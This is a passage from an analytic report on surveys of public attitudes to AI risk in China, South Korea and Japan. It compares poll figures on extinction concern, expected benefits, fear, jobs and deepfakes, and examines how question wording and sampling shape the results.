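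South Koreans' agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority is weak evidence about what they think will happen. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably want governments to prioritize it. Respondents can also agree without moving pandemics or nuclear war down the list. A habit of agreeing with pollsters' statements may account for some of the 16-point gap between South Korea and Germany.

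Deltapoll also asked whether AI brings more risks or more benefits. In South Korea, the largest group chose benefits. Support for prioritising extinction risk was highest there, yet the country was also one of the three most favourable to AI, along with Italy and Singapore. In Japan, the largest group chose risks, as in the United States and Britain. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys of young people and Ipsos's question about rogue AI, in which Japanese respondents seemed calm.

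Deltapoll measured worry about humans losing control of AI in nine countries. In nearly all of them, more than half the respondents were worried, and similar majorities worried about AI helping to design biological weapons.

### The survey of elite Chinese students

The most detailed evidence from China comes from students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University on 18–20 April 2024. These are China's two leading universities, and many of their graduates will have influential jobs. The researchers used each university's Treehole (树洞), an online platform open only to current students, and checked internet addresses to exclude outsiders. They paid respondents a random sum of 3 to 20 yuan.

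About 60% of the respondents were men. Corvino and Li thought this was close to the true share at the two universities and did not weight the answers. They give results by sex for only one question, on which 82.9% of men and 75.8% of women expected AI to do more good than harm. Weighting men and women equally would have lowered the total by less than a percentage point.

Most of the questions came from American polls, especially an April 2023 survey of 2,444 US adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The table compares the students' answers with American answers from that poll and from a YouGov poll the same spring.

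| Subject | Chinese students, April 2024 | US adults, spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree it could be one, 64% disagree | YouGov: 44% think AI very or somewhat likely to cause extinction |
| AI becoming more intelligent than people | 50% agree it will, 33% disagree | Rethink Priorities: 67% think it at least moderately likely |
| Worry about AI in daily life | 31% worried | Rethink Priorities: 28% worry a fair amount or more |
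| More good than harm from AI | 80% agree, 7% disagree | Rethink Priorities: 48% expect more good, 31% more harm |
| A pause in developing some AI systems | 35% support, 43% oppose | Rethink Priorities: 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Government regulation | 85% support, 6% oppose | Rethink Priorities: 70% support, 21% oppose |

The students were much more hopeful about AI than the Americans and less inclined to think that it could threaten humanity, but they reported at least as much worry about it in their daily lives. The comparison isn't exact, because a fifth of the students gave a neutral answer, while Rethink Priorities' respondents chose between degrees of worry. Still, nothing here suggests that the students' hopes for AI had stopped them from worrying about it.

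It is unclear whether Corvino and Li's 17% measures worry or risk belief. They print the question as how worried the students were that AI could "eventually pose a threat to the human race", but report the answers as agreement or disagreement that it could. The contrast with YouGov's 44%, which is about likelihood, could therefore be partly due to the wording. The two groups also differ in much more than nationality, and a fairer comparison would be with undergraduates at Harvard and Stanford.

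#### Last among causes of extinction, third among worries about AI

Corvino and Li asked the students to rank possible causes of human extinction by likelihood. Misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from what people intend) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. It received the fewest first-place rankings and the lowest score across all places in the ranking.

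The students then ranked AI risks by how concerning they were. Surveillance and loss of privacy ranked highest, with 27% of first-place votes. Existential risk received the second-most first-place votes and came third overall, just behind misinformation. It ranked above wealth inequality, political tension and bias, which are problems people can already see.

These two results are compatible because the students were comparing AI catastrophe with different things. A student at Tsinghua might think nuclear war has a 5% chance of ending humanity, each of the other dangers 2%, and AI 1%. This student would put AI last in the first ranking. The second ranking doesn't include nuclear war, and the alternatives are problems like biased hiring software. The same student could easily put a 1% chance of extinction near the top of that list, since extinction would be so much worse than the rest.

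#### Regulation and cooperation with the United States

Most of the 85% who wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI can't have been motivated by fear of extinction. Even if every student who agreed that AI could threaten humanity also supported regulation, at least four in five supporters would have other reasons. These may include concerns about misinformation and surveillance, although the state itself does much of the surveillance. The question also didn't mention any downsides of regulation.

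Corvino and Li also asked students whether they agreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61% disagreed and 26% agreed. They take this to mean that most students think safe development requires cooperation. Many probably do, but students who think AI won't be safe whatever the two governments do would also have disagreed.

Preference falsification is a bigger problem for the questions on regulation and cooperation than for the others. Corvino and Li point out that support for both matches the government's position, and that respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, although the answers were otherwise anonymous. It is less clear which answer about human extinction a cautious student would think safe. Official enthusiasm for AI might discourage pessimistic answers, but the Chinese government has also signed international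 statements about AI risk.

#### Other results from China

Two surveys by the Center for Long-term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, had broadly similar results, although Corvino and Li report only a few of them. In the first, which had a broader Chinese sample, 27% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. If those were separate answers, about a third supported some kind of pause, almost the same share as among the elite students. Support was much higher, at 91%, for a mandatory ethics and safety framework for AI models used in social services. In the second survey, of students and scholars in fields related to AI, 76% believed that "strong AI" (强人工智能), a term that includes human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable.

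*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares how people in China and Germany rate a long list of statements about AI. Chinese respondents gave a risk score of 40 both to AI surpassing human intelligence and to AI supervising private life, on a scale that appears to run from −100 to 100. Criminal misuse scored 100, which means everyone who rated it chose the maximum. That is very unlikely in a large sample, so each score probably comes from only a few people, and the 40 deserves little weight.

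### Ranking, rating and open questions

AI also came last when Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. 4% chose AI, compared with 8% for pandemics, the next-lowest, and 42% for nuclear war. The Chinese students' low ranking of AI therefore can't show that they took it less seriously than Americans did.

The American polls of spring 2023 also show how much the form of the question matters. In April, 4% of respondents chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. YouGov set no time limit and got 44%, but its answer options were also different, so the time limit probably doesn't explain the whole increase from 22%.

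A ranking shows only the order of the dangers. If everyone in a country thought nuclear war had a 30% chance of ending humanity and AI a 20% chance, nobody would choose AI as the most likely cause, even though everyone would see a large risk from it. Ratings, by contrast, let respondents call every danger likely without comparing them, as some of Ipsos's respondents may have done with asteroids.

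The number of causes people can pick also affects how many pick AI. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that 9–16% of people, depending on the country, put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, while 53–65% included nuclear war. The shares for AI are higher than Rethink Priorities' 4%, but people could pick three causes instead of one, so the difference isn't evidence that concern has grown.

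Someone who brings up an AI takeover in answer to an open question had probably thought about it already, whereas someone who ticks "somewhat likely" may never have considered it before. The fear of AI that "takes control" seems to have come up in this unprompted way in Public First's international poll. GZERO Media reports that many respondents described such scenarios but gives no share for Japan, so it is impossible to tell how often Japanese respondents mentioned them. "Takes control" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the end of human government or software that decides who gets a loan. An open question will also miss people who believe extinction is possible but think first of their jobs.

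Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. This approach could be especially useful in China, because people who don't want to seem unhinged or disloyal may be more honest about others' opinions than about their own. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who held that view themselves, though Rethink Priorities notes that people may simply have overestimated how many others were afraid. Corvino and Li copied much of the rest of the poll but do not report this question. In Beijing, a large gap between students' stated views and their guesses about classmates would at least have been a warning that their own answers might not be candid.

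### How much results from 2023 and 2024 can still show

All the direct results from East Asia with published national or student figures date from 2023 or 2024. AI systems have since become far more capable, and they now do long tasks on their own that earlier models could not have attempted. Answers about whether AI can surpass humans are probably the most outdated. According to Corvino and Li, around 90% of the AI students and scholars in the Chinese survey expected strong AI only "after 2120". The same people are unlikely to say this today.

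Fear of extinction has not necessarily risen as AI has improved. Ipsos's average for a rogue AI was 27% in late 2022, and the World Economic Forum (2023) wondered how it would change after AI's highly publicized advances. It rose to 35% in 2023 but was still 35% a year later, though AI had kept improving. In the United States, concern about AI ending humanity grew by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. AI can evidently improve without changing the views of a large part of the public, so no simple correction would bring an old Korean or Chinese figure up to date.

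A change of that size would reverse some of these findings but not others. If 19% of the Chinese students had since moved from disagreeing to agreeing that AI could threaten the human race, more would still disagree (45%) than agree (36%). But a shift of just over four points would reverse the students' opposition to a pause. South Korea could also have lost its first place in support for making the prevention of extinction a global priority, since opinion in any of the other eight countries may have moved faster.

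AI's low rank among causes of extinction may well have lasted longer. Nuclear war was still far ahead of AI in YouGov's more recent comparison of Western countries, and people seem to have a settled idea of what might end the world. We don't know whether that is true in China, because no repeat of the student survey has come to light. Many of the students who answered it in April 2024 have now left university, so a repeat on the same two platforms would mostly measure a different group.

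## What South Koreans expect and fear from AI

More South Koreans expect AI to help their country's economy than to improve their own lives. The newest evidence is a survey of 2,067 people aged 15 to 69, conducted by the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state research institute, together with the science ministry and nine academic associations. KISDI presented the results in Seoul on 3 December 2026. According to IANS's *AI transition to benefit S. Korean economy* (2026), 65.7% of respondents expected the economy to grow in the ten years after an AI transformation. Only 41.1% thought it could improve life for them and their families, and 24.5% thought it could help their household finances, while 71.1% expected that it could widen gaps in wealth and pay.

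At least 41.2% of respondents (65.7 − 24.5) must have expected economic growth but no gain for their own household, because only 24.5% expected their household finances to improve. Similarly, at least 36.8% (65.7 + 71.1 − 100) must have expected both growth and wider gaps.

The roughly three quarters who did not expect better finances may include people who expected no change rather than a loss, such as a pensioner who thinks AI will not affect her budget. A KISDI researcher interpreted the results as a matter of distribution and called for measures to ensure that AI benefits wages and the employment safety net. In *국민 66% “AI로 韓 경제 성장할 것”*, the reporter 이 (2026) also mentions calls for institutions that spread the proceeds of growth.

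The Korean economy in autumn 2026 showed much the same combination of national growth and stagnant household budgets. In September, exports were 83.5% higher than a year earlier, and about half of them were semiconductors, which AI data centres need in huge numbers. But the Korea Development Institute, another state think tank, found that slow wage growth and high prices were limiting what households could buy, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's economic recovery yet to benefit households broadly* (2026). Some respondents may have assumed that these conditions would continue.

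Experience at work is consistent with this. The Bank of Korea surveyed 16,342 employed people in August and September 2026 and found that 66.5% used generative AI for work, up from 51.8% in 2025. *Korean workers embrace AI, but productivity gains remain elusive* (Lee, 2026) reports that users saved 9.2% of their working time, or about 3.7 hours of a 40-hour week. Time saved was only weakly correlated with doing more or better work. Someone who finishes a report sooner but earns the same salary has good reason to find AI convenient without expecting it to improve the family's finances.

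Optimism about the national economy also appears in other polls. Public First surveyed 1,057 South Korean adults for a report published in August 2026, and 69% thought AI would be a key driver of growth (남, 2026, *"AI 없이 성장 없다"…국민 69% "성장 핵심 동력 될 것"*). The report promotes investment in AI, so the choice of questions may have favoured good news. Respondents also named skill with AI tools as the most important requirement for getting a good job, ahead of qualifications, experience and contacts. That answer could reflect either hope about AI or dread of having to learn the tools.

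### Hope and fear from 2023 to 2025

*2025년 인공지능 인식조사* (2025), by the polling company Hankook Research (한국리서치), provides the longest run of Korean data. The company first surveyed 1,000 adults about AI in January 2020, and its latest available survey ran from 27 to 30 June 2025. The table starts in 2023 because most of the questions were new that year, and because the 2020 questionnaire had no "don't know" option for the statements about AI's future effects, which probably raised agreement.

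| Answer | April 2023 | June–July 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on my life | 39% | 50% | 52% |
| AI has a positive effect on our society | 61% | 66% | 70% |
| I feel hopeful about AI's progress (*gidaegam*, 기대감) | 77% | 82% | 79% |
| I feel fear about AI's progress (*duryeoum*, 두려움) | 58% | 61% | 60% |
| AI will be a new engine of growth for the economy | 77% | 74% | 81% |
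| AI will make invasions of privacy a bigger problem | 72% | 71% | 77% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 68% | 64% | 68% |
| AI will reduce human abilities | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| The country is well prepared for problems caused by AI | 12% | 20% | 23% |
| The country is not well prepared | 57% | 60% | 50% |

The share of South Koreans who saw AI as having a positive effect on their own lives rose by 13 points in two years, but fear of where AI is going did not fall. Nearly all of the increase came from a drop in "neither positive nor negative" answers, from 57% to 44%. Only 4% saw a negative effect in any of the three waves. The share who felt friendly toward AI also grew, from 37% to 47%, while the share who felt hostile stayed at roughly a third.

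Hankook Research found that 60% of respondents felt fear about AI, while Pew had found a few months earlier that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited. These findings are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. Hankook Research asked about hope and fear separately, and at least 39% of respondents must have felt both (79 + 60 − 100). Pew's question would have put many of these people in the middle category rather than in the 16%.

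Answers depend heavily on whether a question mentions the respondent. In 2025, 76% agreed with Hankook Research's statement that AI would raise the quality of life, which did not specify whose. When KISDI asked about the quality of life of respondents and their families, the figure was 41.1%. The surveys differ in other ways too, since Hankook Research's figure for economic growth was also about 15 points higher than KISDI's. But even if such differences account for 15 of the 35 points between the quality-of-life answers, about 20 remain.

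### Differences by age and income

The gap between what people think AI does for society and what they think it does for them personally depends strongly on age. The table shows Hankook Research's results for June 2025. Each age group contains only 150 to 195 people, so chance could move a figure by seven or eight percentage points.

| Age | Positive effect on own life | Positive effect on society | Feels fear |
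|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 66% | 46% |
| 30s | 53% | 62% | 55% |
| 40s | 51% | 65% | 60% |
| 50s | 44% | 68% | 66% |
| 60s | 45% | 77% | 64% |
| 70 and over | 55% | 86% | 66% |

The gap was 32 points among people in their sixties, but there was none among the youngest adults. Differences in AI use probably explain part of this. In the year to June 2024, 68% of people aged 18 to 29 had used a chatbot, compared with one or two in ten of those over 50. People who have never used AI have little reason to say it improves their lives, but they can still read that it is good for chip exports. If this is the reason, the gap should shrink as older people take up AI. The gap KISDI found in expectations about money may not shrink, because using AI more doesn't by itself raise anyone's income.

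Richer South Koreans were more likely than poorer ones to see a positive effect from AI on their own lives, but about equally likely to see one on society. In households earning at least 6 million won a month, 57% saw a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 47% in households earning less than 3 million. For society, the figures were 70% and 71%.

Hankook Research suggests that young adults are less afraid because they use AI and don't have to imagine it. Its data give only mixed support for this. Among people who had noticed AI's progress in their daily lives, 62% felt fear, compared with 53% of those who had not, and the figures were the same for people who were and were not interested in AI. Contact with AI therefore seems to go with slightly more fear. But noticing progress isn't the same as using a chatbot, so the suggestion may still be right. Fear of losing a job can't be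 the whole explanation either, since people over 70, most of whom have presumably retired, were as afraid as people in their fifties.

The over-70s are also the most hopeful group, at 86%. Only 35% of them felt hostility, slightly below the average for all adults, so a habit of saying yes to every feeling on the list doesn't explain their answers well.

### Who completes the survey

Hankook Research invites respondents by text message and email from a pool of about 970,000 people. It fills quotas for region, sex and age, then weights the answers to match the population register. In June 2025 it invited 35,245 people, of whom 2,107 started the questionnaire and 1,000 (2.8% of those invited) completed it. The company gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, but notes that this assumes random selection.

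In a quota survey, some people answer the invitation after the pollster already has enough respondents of their age and sex, so a completion rate of 2.8% does not mean that the other 97.2% refused. Still, people who respond quickly to a web survey may well be unusual. Three quarters of the sample were interested in AI, which is plausible for South Korea but could also mean that enthusiasts were more willing to take part.

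It is possible to estimate how much this would matter. Suppose that only 55% of South Korean adults are interested in AI. If interested people in the population answer like those in the sample, and likewise for uninterested people, the share who feel fear would be

0.55 × 62% + 0.45 × 53% ≈ 58%

instead of 60%. The share who see a positive effect on their own lives would fall much further, from 52% to about 44%, because the two groups differ more on that question. Too many enthusiasts in the sample would thus make South Koreans look more satisfied with AI than they are but hardly change the estimate of fear. The calculation can't correct for other differences, such as those between people who trust pollsters and people who don't.

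### The harms that pollsters list

Hankook Research found that 77% of respondents expect AI to cause privacy problems, 68% expect inequality, and 59% expect a loss of human ability. These percentages measure how many people expect each problem, not how bad they think it would be. All three rose between 2024 and 2025, but the rise for inequality may be due to chance and only returned it to its 2023 level.

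None of the reported items is about extinction or loss of control. The statement about human ability comes closest, because a society that has forgotten how to do important work can't easily take it back from AI systems. But respondents who agree with it are at least as likely to be thinking of students who can no longer write an essay, so their agreement shouldn't count as belief in a catastrophe.

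Without such a question, it is impossible to say whether South Koreans worry more about privacy than extinction, or whether they think extinction is unlikely. It is also unclear what the 60% who feel fear are afraid of. That share could have stayed the same since 2023 even if fear of losing control of AI had doubled while fear for jobs declined.

The question about preparedness is broader. Hankook Research told respondents that AI was causing, or would cause, various new problems, and asked whether the country was ready to deal with them. In 2025, 50% said it wasn't, 23% said it was, and 27% didn't know. Those who said it wasn't could have been thinking of a rogue AI or of voice-cloning fraud.

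Confidence in the country's preparations has grown since 2023, when only 12% thought it was well prepared. South Korea's new AI law is probably not the main reason, because in December 2025 about 72% of adults had never heard of it or knew only its name. The wording of the question also matters. In 2023, the share who told Ipsos that their government could handle an escaped AI defence system was about four times the share who told Hankook Research that the country was prepared. People may trust the government to cope in an emergency without believing it has planned for one, or the Ipsos question may have encouraged favourable answers.

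An earlier government poll came closer to covering the causes of a catastrophe, but it did not measure the scale of harm people expected. The science ministry surveyed 765 people online in June and July 2024. *Six out of 10 Koreans believe AI brings more benefits than risks*, in the Maeil Business Newspaper (매일경제), reports that 18.5% named harm from malfunctions and other technical errors as a potential risk, and 18.3% named malicious use. A malfunction could be anything from a wrong bank statement to a power grid failure. The poll also found that 57.3% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 19.1% thought the opposite, and 55% considered innovation more important than regulation.

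### Deepfakes and other fake images

South Koreans are much more negative about AI when asked about a harm they can picture. The Korea Media and Communications Commission, a government body, surveyed 9,296 pupils and 7,521 adults in autumn 2025 about online abuse involving AI, such as deepfake videos. Eastern Mirror's *More than 80 per cent of South Korea's teenagers and adults* reports that 89.4% of the pupils and 87.6% of the adults recognised that it was serious. Pupils worried most about how easy such material is to make, and adults about the harm being repeated.

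In 2025, 42.3% of pupils and 15.8% of adults had been involved in online abuse, with or without AI, yet adults were almost as likely as pupils to call abuse involving AI a serious problem. People apparently judge how serious such abuse is mainly from what they hear about it. This is relevant to catastrophic risk, which nobody can judge from experience.

Fewer people worry about becoming victims themselves. In August 2026 the labour rights group Workplace Gapjil 119 commissioned a survey of 1,000 workers, and 53.1% were concerned that someone could use their workplace photos for AI-assisted sex crimes. The share was 58.2% among women and 49% among men (Lee, 2026, *Half of Korean workers fear workplace photos could be used*). Only 11.6% said their employer had rules for preventing and responding to such crimes.

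So South Koreans see more of both AI's benefits and its harms in society than in their own lives. People may generally expect large changes, good or bad, to happen mostly to others. That could explain some of the modest expectations for household finances in KISDI's results, rather than a belief that the rich will take the gains. The comparison is loose, though, because calling a problem serious is easier than saying that you personally worry about it. And 71.1% told KISDI that gaps could widen, so beliefs about distribution must also explain part of the results.

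Young adults are the least afraid of AI's progress, but they are the most negative about the images and videos it produces. In December 2025, 47% of people aged 18 to 29 had a negative view of this material, compared with 32% of all adults, according to Hankook Research's *AI 생성 이미지·영상 인식조사* (2026). Only 15% of all adults had a positive view, and 53% chose the middle answer. Among those aged 18 to 29, 76% said that AI images and videos weaken trust in the media and public institutions.

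The survey also tested whether respondents could tell AI images from real photographs. Shown four of each, they identified four of the eight correctly on average, no better than guessing. People aged 18 to 29 were the most confident but did about as well as everyone else. Most respondents (77%) expected the legal duty to label AI material to reduce the spread of fake images. But when Hankook Research showed them a labeled AI video, only 39% noticed the label, and only 14% of people in their sixties did. A safety rule can therefore have wide support among people it would not protect very well.

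### Young people's jobs

Even if they like using AI, many young South Koreans expect it to threaten their jobs or the jobs they want. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business association, surveyed 1,000 people aged 19 to 34 who had a job or were looking for one, and published the results in August 2026. *Young people expect AI to replace desired jobs within 5 years* (Park, 2026) reports that 53.9% thought AI would probably replace or scale back their current or desired job within five years. The figure was 63.8% among job seekers and 49.4% among those in work.

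Office workers, managers and professionals were more pessimistic (58.4%) than manual workers. Two thirds of all respondents worried that they will have fewer chances to advance if AI takes over entry-level tasks, and about as many expected differences in AI skill to widen income and career gaps among young people. Yet 64.7% said AI improves their expertise and makes them more competitive.

These answers are consistent with the low level of fear among young adults in June 2025. A person can expect a job to shrink without feeling afraid, especially if five years seems long enough to change plans. The Federation also asked about something more specific, and did so 14 months later. Fear among young adults may have risen in the meantime, but without a 2026 wave of the Hankook Research series there is no direct way to check.

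Young people's pessimism about jobs has some basis in the hiring figures, though respondents who blame AI may be partly wrong about the cause. Among 113 large companies that disclosed their hiring, the number of new recruits fell by 15.3% between 2023 and 2025. Park reports that the imbalance between young and old workers was greatest in sectors that depend on domestic demand, including retail, food, construction, telecommunications and insurance. Several of these are not sectors where one would expect AI to replace people first, and weak consumer spending is at least as good an explanation.

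South Koreans who are optimistic about AI and growth may still be pessimistic about the country. In a survey by the Ministry of Planning and Budget, more than six in ten young people expected economic and social conditions to be worse in 20 years, according to The Korea Times' *62% of young Koreans expect country to be worse off* (2026). About a quarter of respondents named housing as the country's most serious problem, but that result doesn't show where they would rank AI.

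### Culture and politics

Polls also miss hopes and opposition that their questions don't cover. The Harvard Korea Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* (August 2026) covers the first year of a research project on AI's place in Korean culture, politics and society. Institute fellows presented preliminary work from the project at a colloquium in April, and several of their subjects relate to the difference between national and personal expectations.

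Han Na Jun studies "Sovereign AI", the idea that a country should have its own AI, and treats it as a notion that businesses and politicians both use for their own purposes. If people mostly hear about AI as a national project, that could explain why they give more hopeful answers about the nation. A person might tell KISDI that the economy will grow partly because growth is the stated aim of government policy. This explanation is a guess, since Jun's project describes the debate but does not measure its effect on opinion.

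Jaeyeon Jeon asks why a growing number of South Koreans report feeling comforted by chatbots. A survey question about household finances would not capture this personal benefit, and people asked about quality of life in ten years might not think of it. Comfort may help explain why Hankook Research found more friendliness toward AI each year. Nayun Eom, by contrast, studies resistance to AI in South Korea, starting with schools, and Soojin Kim examines how the law has failed to keep up with new forms of digital violence against women. A parent who objects to AI in her daughter's classroom might still tell a pollster that AI has a positive effect on society.

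None of the seven studies presented in April was mainly about extinction or loss of control. The project adds to what is known about everyday hopes and conflicts, but it has the same gap as the polls on those risks.

### Calm about catastrophe, or rarely asked

These findings could mean that South Koreans are calm about the possibility of an AI catastrophe, or that pollsters have rarely asked them about it and nobody knows how worried they are.

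South Koreans' answers to general survey questions about AI are mixed, and none of them is about catastrophe. Some suggest calm. Very few South Koreans see a negative effect on their own lives, and in 2024 three times as many expected AI to bring more benefits than risks as expected the reverse. The essay *Why do South Koreans love AI so much?* (2026) cites Pew's 16% as a sign that South Koreans are optimistic. But most also feel fear when they think about AI's progress, and in 2025 half thought the country was badly prepared for the problems AI would cause.

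South Koreans were at least as concerned as Americans on the few direct questions about a rogue AI and about making the prevention of extinction a global priority, all of which came from international polls. The Korean polls described here covered growth, privacy, jobs, inequality and fake images, and reported no results on extinction or loss of control.

This omission is weak evidence about attitudes in 2026, although pollsters do tend to ask about what people already discuss. Hankook Research introduced its statements about privacy and human ability in April 2023, a month before the AI scientists' statement on extinction, and then repeated them, as pollsters must to measure trends. The subject does come up in South Korea now. 박 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026] 최기영이 꺼낸 '콘택트'…AI 시대, 인류는 준비됐나*, reports that in October 2026 the former science minister Choi Ki-young urged the country to prepare for AI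 that surpasses humans and escapes their control.

The second interpretation is much better supported, but it doesn't imply that South Koreans are secretly alarmed. Many may have no settled view and would make one up if a pollster called. Others may be like Ms Park, the invented translator, whose worry about AI has little to do with extinction.

Adding "AI could escape human control" to Hankook Research's list of harms would not distinguish respondents very well, because majorities already agree with every item on the list and would quite possibly agree with this one too. It would be more useful to ask how likely respondents think such an event is within a stated period, and to ask the same about a nuclear war or a new pandemic. By repeating those questions in each wave, the company could also learn whether people who become more afraid of AI are the same kinds of people who come to think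 a catastrophe more likely.

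## What people in Japan and Taiwan expect and fear from AI

The evidence for Japan's reputed pessimism about AI mostly shows that people there expect little from the technology. Much less of it shows that they think AI is dangerous. People in Taiwan seem fairly positive about everyday AI tools, but the most detailed national survey there has no question about catastrophe.

### Low expectations in Japan

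The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's March 2026 article *AI Pessimism in Japan* relies mainly on a 2024 Ipsos survey that included about 1,000 people in Japan. These respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their own lives or society over the next three to five years. People in China were much more hopeful, as were South Koreans in some respects. Japanese attitudes had been even more negative in 2022.

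Someone can expect little benefit from AI without seeing any danger in it. Mr Sato, a hypothetical retired carpenter in Niigata, has never used a chatbot and can't think what he would ask one. He doesn't expect AI to improve his life, but it doesn't frighten him. His daughter, a programmer, uses AI all day and expects it to cure diseases, but she worries that people will lose control of it. In a poll only about benefits, he would look more pessimistic than his daughter, even though she is the one who worries about AI.

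Some of the foundation's own evidence suggests that Japan has many people like Mr Sato. Around 40% of people who did not use AI said they had no need for it, and slightly more said they didn't know how to use it, neither of which is an expression of fear. Companies seem unimpressed too. Japan Today's *Japan ranks lowest among 6 nations in survey on expectations of AI* reports that only 9% of Japanese companies told the consultancy PwC that generative AI had exceeded their expectations. Low expectations should be easy to exceed, so the 9% figure may reflect poor results as well as modest hopes.

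More recent surveys suggest that "pessimism" is too strong a word. When Ipsos repeated its survey in 2026, expectations in Japan were higher than anxiety, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). In a government poll from September 2026, 70% of respondents in Japan had a positive view of AI in health care, according to الشروق's *70% باليابان ينظرون بصورة إيجابية لاستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرعاية الصحية* (2026). But when Deltapoll asked people in Japan in 2023 whether AI brought more risks or more benefits, the largest group chose risks.

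### The economy, distrust and unfamiliarity

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests three causes of Japanese pessimism. The first is a bleak economic outlook, which may lead people to think about what they could lose to AI. Research it cites found that people who worry about AI replacing them at work have more negative views of AI. This may well explain differences between individuals, but it is less convincing for differences between countries, because South Koreans are among the most likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs and were still the least concerned about AI in general in 2025.

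The second suggested cause is distrust of the government and companies that promote AI. Yoneyama, Fan and colleagues found direct evidence of this distrust in *Public Perceptions of the AI system to Support Evacuation*, for which they surveyed 1,000 Tokyo residents aged 20 to 69 from an online panel in December 2023. About 70% said that government bodies were responsible for managing the risks of AI, but only 24% trusted them to do it and 37% did not. For companies, 22% expressed trust and 30% distrust. But distrust of regulators would more obviously lead people to think AI dangerous than useless, so if it were the main cause, Japanese answers should show more fear than indifference.

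The third is unfamiliarity, together with concerns about privacy, unreliable answers and copyright. The foundation admits that pessimism could also cause unfamiliarity, since pessimists have less reason to try AI. A survey by Japan's communications ministry between November 2024 and March 2025 found that 26.7% of people in Japan had ever used generative AI, compared with 59.2% in Germany, 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China, as the science journalist 小岩井 (2026) reports.

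That gap has since narrowed quickly. Generative AI usage in Japan more than doubled to 58.8%, according to the ministry's 2026 white paper, as reported in News On Japan's *Generative AI Usage in Japan More Than Doubles to 58.8%*. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of pessimism, attitudes should have improved a great deal as usage rose. The 2026 Ipsos results fit some improvement, but Pew's 2026 survey suggests that young people in Japan have become more concerned about AI in daily life, even though they are probably its heaviest users.

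The level of use is uncertain. Jiji Press's *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) reports a survey from the same summer in which only 30.8% said they used generative AI. The ministry's earlier figure included everyone who had ever tried it, which could explain the difference if the new figure of 58.8% does too. In a Japanese survey from December 2024, 185 of the 354 people who had used generative AI (52%) used it at least once a month. If the same proportion holds for the ministry's 58.8%, about 31% are regular users, which is almost exactly the Jiji figure. The closeness of the match is partly luck, but it suggests that nearly half of the people who have tried AI rarely use it.

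### How often low expected benefit goes with perceived danger

Yoneyama and colleagues asked about ten AI systems separately, so their results can show whether people who see little benefit also see danger. The table combines the two strongest answers on each five-point scale, except in the third column, which combines the two weakest.

| AI system | Feel a benefit | Feel little or no benefit | Think it dangerous | Want state regulation |
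|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation routes in disasters | 49% | 12% | 14% | 36% |
| Cameras that recognise faces | 38% | 20% | 22% | 56% |
| Advice chatbots | 38% | 20% | 19% | 33% |
| Payment by face scan | 36% | 26% | 49% | 54% |
| Shopping recommendations | 36% | 20% | 22% | 36% |
| Tracking of crowds | 34% | 23% | 28% | 52% |
| Prediction of reoffending | 32% | 23% | 29% | 53% |
| Writing of news articles | 28% | 27% | 34% | 42% |
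| Image and video generation | 27% | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| Assessment of job applicants | 22% | 32% | 35% | 46% |

Most people who felt no benefit from chatbots did not think them dangerous. About 62% of respondents did not report a benefit and 19% saw a danger, so at least 43% reported neither. By the same calculation, at least a third reported neither for every other system except payment by face scan. These figures still overstate how negative people were, because many chose the middle answer. For chatbots, 42% did so, and only 20% said they had little or no benefit. Reporting only the share who see a benefit therefore makes a public like this one look more negative than it is.

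Still, the systems that fewer people found beneficial were usually the ones that more people found dangerous, with a correlation of about −0.6 across the ten systems. Face payment is the main exception. Far more people found it dangerous than any other system, but an above-average share also found it beneficial. Without it, the correlation is about −0.95. The correlation is between systems, not people, and there are only ten of them, but it suggests that a Japanese respondent who sees no use for a new kind of AI may be more inclined to believe it is dangerous.

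Support for regulation depended on more than perceived danger. Only 22% of respondents thought facial recognition cameras were dangerous, but 56% wanted the state to regulate them, the highest share for any system. Privacy is a likely reason, since 54% thought the cameras were likely to leak personal information. None of the ten systems in the survey could plausibly escape human control. The respondents were Tokyo residents on an online panel, who probably know more about AI than most people in Japan.

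### Unforeseen risks and the image of AI as a rule-follower

*人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (Tanibe, 2026), a Waseda University study, deals more directly with the fear that AI might do something nobody planned for. Its web survey covered 1,000 people aged 20 to 69 in December 2024. It found that 46.0% thought AI development had more pluses than minuses, while 16.2% thought the reverse. Respondents rated AI below space exploration, about level with plant-based meat, and above nuclear power, genetically modified crops and meat grown from animal cells.

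Tanibe then listed six possible consequences of the spread of AI: unemployment, too much trust in AI, weaker intellectual abilities, thinner human relationships, damage to human dignity, and unforeseen risks. Respondents most often expected unforeseen risks (65.8%). Since only 16.2% judged AI negatively overall, at least 49.6% of all respondents (65.8 − 16.2) expected unforeseen risks without judging AI negatively. This shows that many people in Japan regard AI as unpredictable, but it doesn't measure belief in catastrophe, because an unforeseen risk could be anything from a new kind of fraud to human extinction.

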